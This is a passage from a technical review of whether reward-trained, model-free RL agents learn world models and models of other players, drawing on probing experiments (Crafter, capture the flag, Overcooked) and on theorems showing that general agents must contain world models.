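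The agent's memory contains much less information about where it will go than about where it has been. Decoders could predict its position ten steps ahead better than chance, but at longer range they did no better than decoders given a memory from an unrelated walk, and by one measure they did worse. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent would not take a path if it could foresee having to turn back. This agent seems to decide much of its route as it goes, unlike the DRC, which stores routes up to about fifty moves ahead.

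### A predictor that nobody trained to predict

A map records where things are. To find out whether reward can also teach a network how things change, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, used a method they call *observational dropout*. At each step, the agent sees the real state $s$ with probability $p$. Otherwise it sees the output of an internal network $M$, which computes a substitute from the agent's last observation $o$, real or not, and its last action $a$:

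$$o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p \\ M(o_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

The policy receives no sign of which kind of observation it has been given. Training adjusts the policy and $M$ together to increase the reward earned in the real environment. It never compares $M(s_t, a_t)$ with $s_{t+1}$, whereas an ordinary world model learns by reducing the difference between them.

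Whether this is model-free is debatable. The training algorithm is model-free, and Freeman and colleagues note that the policy and $M$ can be regarded as a single large policy. But they also designed $M$ as a separate network that takes an observation and an action and returns an output in the form of an observation. So the experiment tests whether reward alone will turn $M$ into a predictor, and leaves open whether a predictor would form in a network without such a part.

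In the first test, the agent had to move a cart so that a pole hanging from it swung upright and stayed balanced. The agent still managed this when it saw only 10% of the real observations. With 5%, it succeeded about half the time.

The policy could have succeeded by using $M$'s output as a kind of private memory, even if $M$ predicted nothing. Freeman and colleagues made this less likely by using small policies. As a more convincing test, they trained a new policy from scratch entirely inside $M$ and then moved it to the real cart. When $M$ came from agents that had seen about 3 to 5% of the observations, some of these policies could swing up the real pole and balance it for a while. The new policies failed when $M$ came from agents that had seen most observations, because those agents had not needed predictions and so $M$ had not learned to make them.

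New policies learned better from the best of these accidental predictors than from a network of the same size that the researchers had trained explicitly to predict. The advantage disappeared when they made the explicit predictor ten times as wide.

The errors in $M$ followed a pattern. In one case, the simulated pole came to rest at a slant, which a real pole would never do. Freeman and colleagues explain that only the swing-up requires good predictions. Balancing a nearly upright pole is easy enough that an occasional glimpse of the real state suffices. To show how easy it is, they design a controller for a randomly chosen model of the pole. The controller often balances the real pole too, even though the model is wrong about nearly everything. So a working policy is good evidence of an accurate model only if an inaccurate model would fail at the task.

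Similar gaps appeared in a grid world where an agent collects apples and avoids fires. The agent sees only the squares around it, so when it moves right, everything in view should shift one square to the left. In a typical case, the model $M$ predicted this shift well for moves down and to the right but not for moves up or to the left, and this was enough for the agent to do well.

This $M$ was a convolutional network with 1,201 parameters. A fully connected network with about nine times as many parameters produced output that bore no recognisable relation to the next observation, yet the agents that used it performed only somewhat worse. The architecture can therefore determine whether the same training produces a readable predictor or an unreadable memory.

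In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames withheld. $M$ worked on compressed images, and the researchers had trained the compression separately. $M$ predicted how the car would move relative to the road and sometimes anticipated a bend. It also predicted a bend that did not exist, and the next real frame corrected the error.

### Model-based choices in the two-step task

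Freeman and colleagues could inspect $M$ directly. Psychologists usually have only the choices of a person or a rat to study, and they developed the *two-step task* to infer from those choices whether the subject uses a model. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave this task to a recurrent network in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes a theory of how the brain learns from reward.

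Each trial begins with a choice between two actions, $A_1$ and $A_2$. $A_1$ leads to state $S_1$ with probability 0.8 and to $S_2$ with probability 0.2. For $A_2$ the probabilities are reversed. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. These reward probabilities have a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial, so the agent has to keep working out which state is currently more likely to give a reward.

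Trials in which a rare transition leads to a reward show how the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses $A_1$, makes the rare transition to $S_2$, and gets a reward there. A model-free learner keeps a value for each action and raises the value of $A_1$ because a reward followed it. If both values start at 0.5 and the learner moves the chosen action's value a tenth of the way towards the reward of 1, $A_1$ rises to 0.55 while $A_2$ stays at 0.5. The learner becomes more likely to choose $A_1$ again.

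A model-based learner takes the reward as evidence about $S_2$. If it had no idea which state was rich, it should now think $S_2$ is the rich one with probability 0.9. It then expects a reward from $S_2$ with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and from $S_1$ with probability 0.18. (The small chance of a swap changes these numbers only slightly.) Since $A_2$ usually leads to $S_2$, the values of the actions are

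$$Q(A_2) = 0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.69, \qquad Q(A_1) = 0.2 \times 0.82 + 0.8 \times 0.18 \approx 0.31$$

So it should switch to $A_2$, although $A_1$ is the action that was just followed by a reward. The two learners differ only after rare transitions:

| What followed the first choice | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeats it | repeats it |
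| Common transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | repeats it | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | tends to switch | repeats it |

Wang and colleagues used an actor-critic method to train a 48-unit LSTM on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The network received its previous action and reward along with its observation. The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new episodes, so it had to store anything it learned during an episode in its hidden state. They call this *meta-reinforcement learning* because a slow learning algorithm that changes the weights has produced a fast one that runs in the activations.

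Eight networks trained from different random seeds all made choices like those of the model-based learner. The critic's value estimates also fitted a model-based account. For one network, the researchers calculated the *reward prediction error* at each step, which is the difference between the critic's prediction and the outcome. They compared these errors with those of a model-based planner and a standard model-free algorithm run on the same trials. The planner's errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's errors, and the part of the model-free errors that did not overlap with the planner's explained almost none.

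A model-free training method had thus produced behaviour that psychologists regard as evidence of a model. This evidence is less reliable than it looks, because Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had shown that some model-free strategies produce the same behaviour. They can do so because where a reward arrives is correlated with which action is worth choosing next.

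The arithmetic shows why this is a problem here. If $q$ is the probability that $S_2$ is the rich state, the difference in value between the two actions is

$$Q(A_2) - Q(A_1) = (0.8 - 0.2)(0.9 - 0.1)(2q - 1) = 0.48\,(2q - 1)$$

This is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. The best policy is therefore to choose $A_2$ when $S_2$ is probably rich and $A_1$ when it probably isn't. The transition probabilities were the same in every training episode, so the network could have learned this rule directly from reward, without representing where each action leads. Wang and colleagues also analysed how the last five trials influenced each choice, and they say this analysis rules out one model-free alternative. But a network that tracks $q$ across all past trials and applies the rule could choose exactly as a planner does. Its critic could also learn the average return for each value of $q$, so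 the prediction errors do not distinguish such a network from a planner either.

The network does have to keep track of which state is rich, and the researchers found this kind of record in a simpler task, where only one of two targets gave a reward and which one sometimes switched. When the reward for one target changed, the critic's estimate for the other changed too, before the network had tried it again. The activity of the network's units formed separate clusters depending on which target was currently rewarded.

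### What a value estimate can show

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, looked for knowledge of a game's rules in the agent's critic. They used PPO to train an agent to play Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and studied it after ten billion steps. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters while keeping up its food, water and energy. It earns +1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and +0.1 or −0.1 for each point of health it gains or loses. Many achievements depend on others. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond.

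The researchers took recorded states, changed specific features while leaving everything else alone, and measured how the critic's value estimate changed. For diamonds, they used 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond with an iron pickaxe in its inventory, just before collecting one for the first time. They made versions of each state without the pickaxe, without the diamond and without either. If the critic had learned that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, it should value the original state most, and it did in 95.6% of cases. An equivalent test with iron and the stone pickaxe gave the expected result in 87.7% of cases. Changing a ripe plant into an unripe one, which the agent cannot eat, lowered the value in 99.3% of cases.

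Having water in view should also matter more when the agent is low on health, and most when it is thirsty as well. In 82% of states, the critic gave water the greatest added value when both were true. The figure for food was 83%.

Surprisingly, the critic usually assigns a lower value when the agent has more items. The researchers took one state from early in each episode and one from late in it, and swapped their inventories. In 89% of episodes, both states received a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. Each achievement earns a reward only once, and the agent has no memory, so a full inventory is good evidence that few rewards are left.

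Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. They argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would value a diamond whether or not the agent could collect it. But this argument addresses only the simplest correlation, between diamonds and reward. During training, states with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe often came just before a reward of +1, but states with a diamond and no pickaxe did not. A network can learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together are worth about one point without representing what the pickaxe does to the diamond.

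The critic could pass the diamond test without combining the two facts. If it added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.3 for a pickaxe, the state with both would still rank first. The inventory result makes this unlikely, because extra items tend to lower the value. Still, a better test would check whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present than when it isn't. The food and water tests check for this kind of interaction.

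The definition of the value function shows what is missing. For a policy $\pi$,

$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[r(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\big]$$

A correct value depends on the transition probabilities $p$ on the right-hand side, but the critic outputs only the sum. An expected reward of 0.5 could come from a 50% chance of a reward of 1 or from a certain reward of 0.5, and the sum also depends on how often the policy takes each action. In some settings, one can recover transition probabilities from Q-values, but this critic does not estimate a separate value for each action.

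The agent ended 69% of episodes by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, while running out of food or water would have reduced its reward by 0.1 for every point of health lost. In almost all of these episodes, its food, water or energy was nearly gone, and in 72% of them the critic estimated a negative return just before the last step. A new agent trained with a penalty of 2 for dying did not do this, and it collected diamonds more often. The first agent's behaviour is also ambiguous. It may have predicted the coming losses, or it may have learned that low supplies are followed by a negative return and walking into lava by a return of zero.

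The study is also limited because it uses a single trained agent and tests mainly whether the agent can collect something immediately. To remove a diamond, the researchers replaced it with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the replacement is not neutral. They also tracked the test results during training and found that the expected orderings became more common as the agent began to succeed at each achievement. Both explanations predict this, since the agent needs experience with diamonds to learn either the rule or the association.

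### Which of these results show a world model

The blind agents have a state representation and come close to having part of a world model. Walls don't move, so a map of them also shows whether a step from a given point will be blocked. An accurate map and the length of a free step, 0.25 metres, are enough to work out the next position for every action. The memory's record of collisions suggests that the network has learned how far a step should take it. In another version of the inheritance experiment, Wijmans and colleagues switched off the second agent's sense of position, leaving it only the inherited memory and its own actions. It often completed walks of up to 5 metres, which requires keeping track of its position by adding up its movements. But the researchers had trained it specifically for this, with extra rewards for turning the right way, so the first agent may not have had the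 same ability. The decoded map is also rough, so transition probabilities derived from it would often be wrong.

Freeman and colleagues provide the best evidence for a world model in the strong sense, because their $M$ takes a state and an action and returns a next state. In the cart-pole task, $M$ was accurate enough to train a policy that worked in the real environment. In the grid world, it modelled the effects of only some actions. Their result shows that reward is enough to train a transition model when the architecture has a component for one and the agent can't do without it. Ordinary agents rarely meet both conditions, but the extension kernels in the DRC show that parts of a transition model can also form in a network with no separate component for one.

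The network in the two-step task needs a state representation that tracks which state is currently more likely to give reward. Its choices are compatible with a world model but don't require one, since a fixed rule for turning that estimate into an action could also produce them. Researchers could test which one the network uses by changing the transition probabilities from one episode to the next. The fixed rule would then fail about as often as it worked, and the network could succeed only by inferring where each action usually leads.

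The Crafter critic provides the weakest evidence of the four. The agent's input already lists the objects in view and the contents of the inventory, so finding these in the network would not be informative. The critic has learned the value of many combinations of them under the agent's own policy. To show that it also represents what actions do, researchers would have to recover the next state from its activations, for instance with a probe that predicts the inventory after an action the agent did not take.

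## Whether agents trained on reward represent the other players

Unlike a wall in Sokoban, which always behaves the same way, another player acts according to their goal and often responds to what the agent has just done. An agent that could predict the other player's actions would earn more reward in many games. Multiplayer games therefore test whether reward can teach a network about other players as well as about walls and boxes.

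### Three levels of representing a player

Suppose an agent A shares a game with a player B. Let $h_t$ be everything A has observed by time $t$, $a_t$ the action A then takes, and $b_{t+1}$ the move B makes afterwards. A's network could contain

- B's position or present goal,
- a forecast of B's next move, $\Pr(b_{t+1} \mid h_t)$,
- a forecast of B's response to each action A might take, $\Pr(b_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$.

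Only the forecast of responses is a world model of B. A position or a goal is a state representation, and the forecast of the next move assumes that A will act as it usually does:

$$\Pr(b_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \sum_{a} \pi_A(a \mid h_t)\,\Pr(b_{t+1} \mid h_t, a)$$

If agents A and B approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides, B might step aside 90% of the time when A keeps walking but only 20% of the time when A stops. If A keeps walking 90% of the time, B's overall probability of stepping aside is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. A network that contains only this overall probability predicts B fairly well, but A couldn't use it to work out that B would probably come through the door if A stopped.

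A could sometimes derive B's responses from forecasts of B's next move. If B's moves depend only on the current position, A can work out how its own action would change the position and forecast from there. But the forecasts would have to be accurate for positions that rarely arise in A's usual play. They would also not account for how people change their behaviour once they learn what A tends to do.

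### Capture the flag

In capture the flag, two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained 30 DeepMind agents together on a version of this game with two players per team and randomly generated maps. Each agent saw only the pixels on its own screen, and its teammates and opponents came from the other 29.

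The agents' reward came from 13 kinds of event, such as a teammate capturing the flag or an opponent picking it up. A second process adjusted the weight of each event so that the agents won more games. The networks also trained on two auxiliary tasks, predicting reward and controlling the pixels on the screen, so the training used more than reward alone. Neither task specifically required a prediction about another player.

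The researchers then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether the agent had recently seen its teammate, and applied each to five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later. For each of the resulting 200 facts, they trained a linear probe on the agent's hidden state at 4.5 million moments. They measured how often a probe gave a higher score to a random "yes" moment than to a random "no" moment, which would be 50% for guessing. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases reached 91%, compared with 70% for an agent trained only with copies of itself. The agents acquired useful facts about the flags before facts about their teammate's situation.

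Single neurons carried some of this information. One was active when the teammate was holding the flag, and another when an opponent had taken the agent's own flag. After 45,000 games, many neurons together encoded whether the teammate had the flag, and by about 200,000 games one neuron was enough. The researchers called a neuron selective if a single threshold on its activity gave the right answer at more than 97% of steps. As with the Sokoban probes, this accuracy is less impressive if the same answer is right at most steps.

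These neurons may encode only whether the other player has the flag. The researchers calculated which pixels most affected a neuron that tracks whether an opponent holds a flag. At first, these pixels showed the opponent carrying it. After someone tagged the carrier and the flag returned to its base, the most important pixels were those of the on-screen display of the flags' status.

The capture-the-flag probes therefore support only the weakest of the three levels. The questions about the future come closest to a forecast, but 20 frames is at most a little over a second, and a player who has a flag now will usually still have it then.

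In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's account of the published work, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) report that the agents also played with 40 people, who rated them as more collaborative than human teammates. Much of this rating could be due to the agents' skill rather than understanding of a partner. Their tagging accuracy was 80%, compared with 48% for people, although they still won more often than people when the researchers reduced their accuracy to a similar level.

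Two professional game testers spent six hours on one complicated map, learned which routes the agents preferred, and then won consistently by avoiding those routes. The agents evidently did not adapt enough to stop them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### Reading another agent's goal

A player's destination is closer to an intention than the fact that they hold a flag. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, looked for it in three agents that must cover three landmarks, one each. At every step, all three receive the reward

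$$r = -\sum_i \min_j d_{ij} - c$$

Here $c$ is the number of collisions, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance from agent $j$ to landmark $i$. (The paper omits the first minus sign, but without it the agents would be rewarded for staying away from the landmarks.) Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the relative positions of everything else. It has no memory and doesn't observe the others' velocities, so it has to guess their destinations from their current positions.

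The researchers used an actor-critic method in which each critic receives every agent's observations and actions during training, while each policy receives only its own agent's observations. They trained linear probes to predict which landmark another agent would occupy at the end of the episode. Probes on the first of the network's two hidden layers were right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The extended journal version, *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), reports 55 to 80% for the same layer. Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer and close to chance for probes on the raw observations.

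The low score on raw observations may make the network look better than it is, because a network can compute distances from coordinates and a linear probe can't. The journal version suggests that the agents might simply assume that everyone goes to the nearest landmark. A much stricter baseline would be to always predict the landmark nearest to the other agent. The agents also have little reason to learn more, since each only needs to know whether its own landmark will be free, not which partner is going where.

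The agents often avoided even this by developing favourite landmarks. In one training run, one agent went to the same landmark in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three. A probe can predict such an agent almost perfectly by always giving the same answer, so the researchers ran their main probe test on agents trained to discourage favourites. They shuffled the order in which the other agents appeared in the input at the start of every episode. Without shuffling, an agent could learn that the partner listed first always goes to a certain place.

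To test whether the agents could adjust to unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues paired each with two programs that always went straight to fixed landmarks. When the agent with the 99% preference found its favourite free, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes. When only one of the others was free, it succeeded in 5% or 2%. The journal version gives averages over five training runs:

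| Training | Success with training partners (%) | Success with fixed-goal partners (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2 | 31.0 |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Shuffled order | 43.0 | 40.4 |
| Several policies for each position | 60.8 | 29.5 |

Training with several policies for each position gave every agent more varied partners, but it didn't help with unfamiliar ones, because the policies still developed favourite landmarks. Shuffling helped because it removed a shortcut the agents had apparently learned in the standard training, a division of labour that made it unnecessary to infer anyone's goal.

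### Changing the represented goal

If an agent uses its representation of a partner's goal, editing that representation should change what the agent does. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, a personal blog post that builds on the Sokoban work, describes such a test with two DRC agents trained on a small grid with three corridors. Each agent has a private goal at the end of one corridor, and they are penalized if they collide on the way.

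At the start of an episode, a linear probe on one agent's memory predicted the partner's corridor no better than chance, with a macro F1 of 0.34. By the fifth step, the score had risen to 0.90. But adding the probe's weights for a chosen corridor to the memory did not redirect the agent. Its action probabilities shifted slightly, and only the edit for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random vector. When Bush and colleagues made the same kind of edit to the Sokoban agent's plan for its own path, the edit succeeded in 98.8% of trials at the last layer, compared with 27.8% for random vectors.

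The post's author suspects that the policy reads the partner's goal along different directions from those the probe found. The policy may also not use the goal at all. By the fifth step, the partner has probably walked most of the way to its corridor, so the probe may be detecting the partner's position, and the post reports no baseline probe on the board to check this. If the board already shows the partner in the right-hand corridor, an edit indicating the left-hand one might have little effect. The two agents also shared one set of weights, which the author recognises as a serious confound.

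The post also describes a failed experiment, in which the author trained two agents on Sokoban levels designed for one player. One agent solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner and avoided the step penalties, so neither had much to gain from representing the other.

Two more studies show what a better intervention would require, although neither examines players trained on reward alone. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing one action also changes the history that all later decisions depend on, so researchers have to let the game continue after an edit. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) edits separate channels for belief and desire in a network that observes other agents and predicts their goals. When the observed moves stay fixed, such an edit can show that the prediction depends on the channel,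 but it doesn't by itself show that a real agent with a different desire would behave as predicted.

### Cooking with people

A poor model of another player can go unnoticed in competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. In a competitive game, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent chooses a branch worth at least 3, and it gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, an agent that assumes a perfect partner chooses a branch that should yield 8, but both players get 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

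They tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook soup together. Each delivery of soup earns both players 20 points, and in cramped kitchens the players easily get in each other's way. They used PPO to train some agents with copies of themselves (*self-play*) and others in a population of three. They trained further agents with a simulated human, a network that imitates recorded games between people. In PPO training, the simulated human was part of the environment.

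The self-play agents scored very well when paired with each other but much worse with a different simulated human. Sixty people then each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agents trained with a simulated human scored higher than both other kinds in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the other two kitchens. Their overall advantage over self-play agents was statistically significant (p = .01) when the researchers excluded games in which people refused to cooperate, but not quite when they included them (p = .06).

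The researchers described some of the failures but cautioned that their explanations were speculative. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top pot, so they waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they kept trying to go around in the same direction and collided with the person until the person gave way. The agents trained with a simulated human used both pots and tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

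Carroll and colleagues also checked how well each policy predicted people's moves by comparing what the person did with what the policy would have done in their place. The self-play policies predicted badly, and the researchers conclude that these agents expect their partner to be like themselves. That expectation would explain the failures, but nobody looked for it inside the networks. A self-play agent may have learned only which actions work well beside a copy of itself, without forecasting the copy's moves.

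People also adapted to their partners. In the smallest kitchen, the self-play agents always carried soup along the same path, and people could learn to keep out of the way. Even the agents trained with a simulated human could not learn to take advantage of this adaptation, because the simulated human never learned anything about its partner. They could learn how it reacts in a given position, but not how a person's reactions change over a game. An agent whose reward comes from people would at least encounter these changes during training.

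### Which partners the training covers

A model of a partner can be useful and still cover only a few partners. Carroll and colleagues showed this with planning algorithms that use an explicit model of the other player. With an exact model of the simulated human, the planner performed well. With a model of a slightly different simulated human, it often got stuck in a loop and earned almost nothing. (The researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning feasible, which made loops more likely.)

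Training with more partners does not necessarily expose an agent to a wider range of behavior. In Overcooked, agents from the population of three played no better with people than the self-play agents did. Three agents that learn together can settle on the same conventions, as Matiisen's agents did with their landmarks. The 30 capture-the-flag agents did much better with people, but Jaderberg and colleagues did not isolate the effect of variety. In a cooperative version without opponents, changing from self-play to a population raised the average from 9 flags to 14, while improvements to the reward and the network raised it to 37. Each team in that test consisted of two copies of the same agent, so neither increase is evidence of better play with unfamiliar partners.

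Carroll and colleagues considered whether the simulated human helped only because its less predictable behaviour exposed the agents to more situations. They thought this unlikely, since training in a population should have helped in a similar way. But a population of three is a weak test. They also acknowledged that a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

An agent can also coordinate with strangers without representing them in much detail. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, studied tasks in which the features of an action can resemble those of an observation, as when someone holds up three fingers to mean three objects. Attention-based networks that processed both sets of features together coordinated better with new partners, including people, without any human training data. This is more direct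 evidence that architecture matters than Matiisen and colleagues' comparison of layers and training schemes. However, two players who both follow an obvious resemblance can understand each other without either predicting how the other would respond to a different signal.

None of these experiments shows that a reward-trained agent has a world model of another player. The corridor game could test for one. Researchers would train an agent with some partners that give way and others that push ahead, using separate weights for each player. At some point in a game, they would make several copies of it, force the agent to take a different action in each, and record how the partner responds. They could then check whether a probe on the agent's memory from before the action predicts all these responses, including responses to actions the agent would never have chosen. They could also check whether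 editing the predicted response changes the agent's choice.

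## Theorems on when a capable policy must contain a world model

Experiments on particular networks can't show whether a capable agent needs a world model, because another network might do equally well without one. A theorem could settle the question. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system, but their *good regulator theorem* establishes much less, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. Under the theorem's assumptions, a good controller responds to each state with a fixed action, which could be the same in every state.

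Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an investigator can work out the transition probabilities of its environment just by giving it goals and observing which action it takes first. This holds however the agent was trained, so it also covers model-free agents.

### The assumptions

The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that do not change. The agent observes the full state and can reach any state from any other. Sokoban doesn't meet this last condition, because no sequence of moves gets a box out of a corner.

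The agent has a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as input and can pursue many different goals. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a chain that the agent must complete in order, and the number of simple goals in the chain is the *depth* $n$. A goal can also allow several alternative chains, so that the agent needs to complete only one. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to judge which is more likely to succeed.

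The theorem measures competence relative to the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, the agent must satisfy

$$\Pr(\psi \mid \pi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} \Pr(\psi \mid \pi')$$

where $\delta$ is the *failure rate*. If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it at least 54% of the time. There is no penalty for taking long.

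### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose an investigator wants to find the probability $p$ that pushing a stiff door gets the agent into the next room. The investigator gives the agent this goal:

- press the left button, then push the door 25 times and get through at most $k$ times, or
- press the right button, then push the door 25 times and get through more than $k$ times.

The buttons stand for any two actions and serve only to commit the agent to one alternative. The agent can reach every state and has unlimited time, so it can return to the door after each push. Its chance of success depends only on which button it presses. The number of successful pushes, $X$, follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of success is $\Pr(X \le k)$ for the left button and $\Pr(X > k)$ for the right.

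Let $p$ be 0.3. For $k = 6$, the right button succeeds with probability 66%. For $k = 7$, the left button is slightly better, at 51%. An optimal agent therefore presses right for every $k$ up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The investigator, who doesn't know $p$, tries each $k$ in turn, sees the switch at 7 and estimates $p$ as 7/25, or 0.28. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a model of the whole environment.

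An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong place. With $\delta = 0.2$, it can choose the worse button only if that button's chance is at least 80% of the better one's, which means at least 44%. In the example, the worse button meets this condition at $k = 7$ but not at 6 or 8, so the agent switches at 7 or 8 and the estimate is 0.28 or 0.32.

The theorem is stated for agents that are competent at all goals of depth $n$, but the proof uses only about $n$ goals for each transition. These goals are still elaborate. For example, the formal language has no basic goal for "at most 12 successes in 25 attempts", so this goal must be written as a list of every allowed order of successes and failures, which contains more than 16 million chains.

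### How accurate the model must be

Each attempt adds two links to the chain (pushing the door, then ending up in the next room or not), and the button adds one more. $N$ attempts therefore make a goal of depth $n = 2N + 1$. Using an inequality that limits how far the switching point can lie from the average number of successes, Richens and colleagues show that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

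For some example values, this gives:

| True probability $p$ | Failure rate $\delta$ | Depth $n$ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 201 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |

Making the goals four times as deep halves the error bound. Depth can also make up for poor performance. For a transition with 50% probability, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy on goals of depth 501 has the same error bound as an optimal agent on goals of depth 51.

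The guarantee is weak for rare transitions, because an error of 0.02 is small in absolute terms but twice as large as a probability of 0.01. If the door opens on 1% of pushes, there is a 78% chance that all 25 pushes fail, so an optimal agent presses left for every $k$. It would do the same if the door opened on 2% of pushes, or never, so these goals give it no reason to learn the difference.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods, because if an agent has to learn a model anyway, its designers might as well build one in. But one could just as well conclude the opposite. If model-free training can produce a general agent, the agent will learn the necessary model without its designers having to build one.

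### Agents that fail at some goals

A realistic agent may do well at most goals of a given depth but fail completely at a few. Its worst-case failure rate is then 1, which makes the bound useless. To see whether the extraction still works, Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. The agents had 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but for goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was only 0.034 for the agents with the most experience, compared with 0.157 for those with the least.

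Deeper goals hardly reduced these errors, which were still 0.031 and 0.155 at depth 600. The remaining error probably comes from the agents' own inaccurate estimates of the probabilities. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each pair about 100 times, and a probability of 0.2 estimated from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, even from a flawed agent, but it does not test whether model-free training produces one.

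Nayebi (2026) proved a version of the theorem in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that requires good performance only on average. Suppose the two buttons have success chances of 75% and 25%, and the agent presses the worse one a fraction $w$ of the time. Its relative loss is then $w(0.75 - 0.25)/0.75$, or two thirds of $w$. If it loses no more than 10%, it presses the worse button at most 15% of the time. Averaging over all the either-or goals bounds the average error of the extracted model, although the estimates for a few transitions could still be far off.

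Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object more fundamentally to the assumption of a uniform failure rate. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, any suboptimal deterministic policy that ignores history does worse than that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that loses 1% of its relative chance of success with every link keeps about 60% of it at depth 51 but only 13% at depth 201.

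This undermines one of the conclusions Richens and colleagues draw, though it doesn't contradict the original theorem, which applies to a fixed depth. They write that for any $\delta$ below 1, one can recover an arbitrarily accurate model by making $n$ large enough. But for the agent that loses 1% per link, $\delta$ rises with $n$, so the bound for $p = 0.5$ is lowest at a depth of about 100, where it is 0.12, and rises at greater depths.

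Lu and colleagues propose judging each transition separately, using goals whose best chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent that does well on these goals must have an accurate estimate of the transition, even if it understands little of the rest of the environment. If the failure rate is zero, their bound on the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the general bound above. If the failure rate is 0.1 and $p = 0.5$, about 0.03 of the bound remains however deep the goals are. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore confirm that an agent knows a transition, but it can't teach an investigator about a transition in an unknown environment.

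### Agents that look only one step ahead

At a depth of 1, the bound on the error is infinite. This could mean that agents with such short-term goals don't need a world model, or only that the proof doesn't cover them. Richens and colleagues settled the question with a second theorem, about *myopic* agents, which care only about the state at the next step. They proved that an optimal myopic agent's choices put no limit on any individual transition probability.

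For each state and each set of target states, a myopic agent needs to know only which action is most likely to lead into the set. In an environment where all actions have the same effect, any pattern of choices is optimal, including the one the investigator has observed. The investigator therefore can't rule out such an environment. Since the probability of reaching a given state there could be anything between 0 and 1, the investigator can't narrow it down.

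Suppose the agent's goal is to be through the door at the next step, and it pushes the door instead of kicking it. It would do this whether pushing and kicking worked 10% and 5% of the time or 90% and 80%, so the choice doesn't reveal either rate. The longer either-or goals remove this ambiguity because they compare the door's success rate with a fixed fraction, $k/25$, instead of with another action's success rate.

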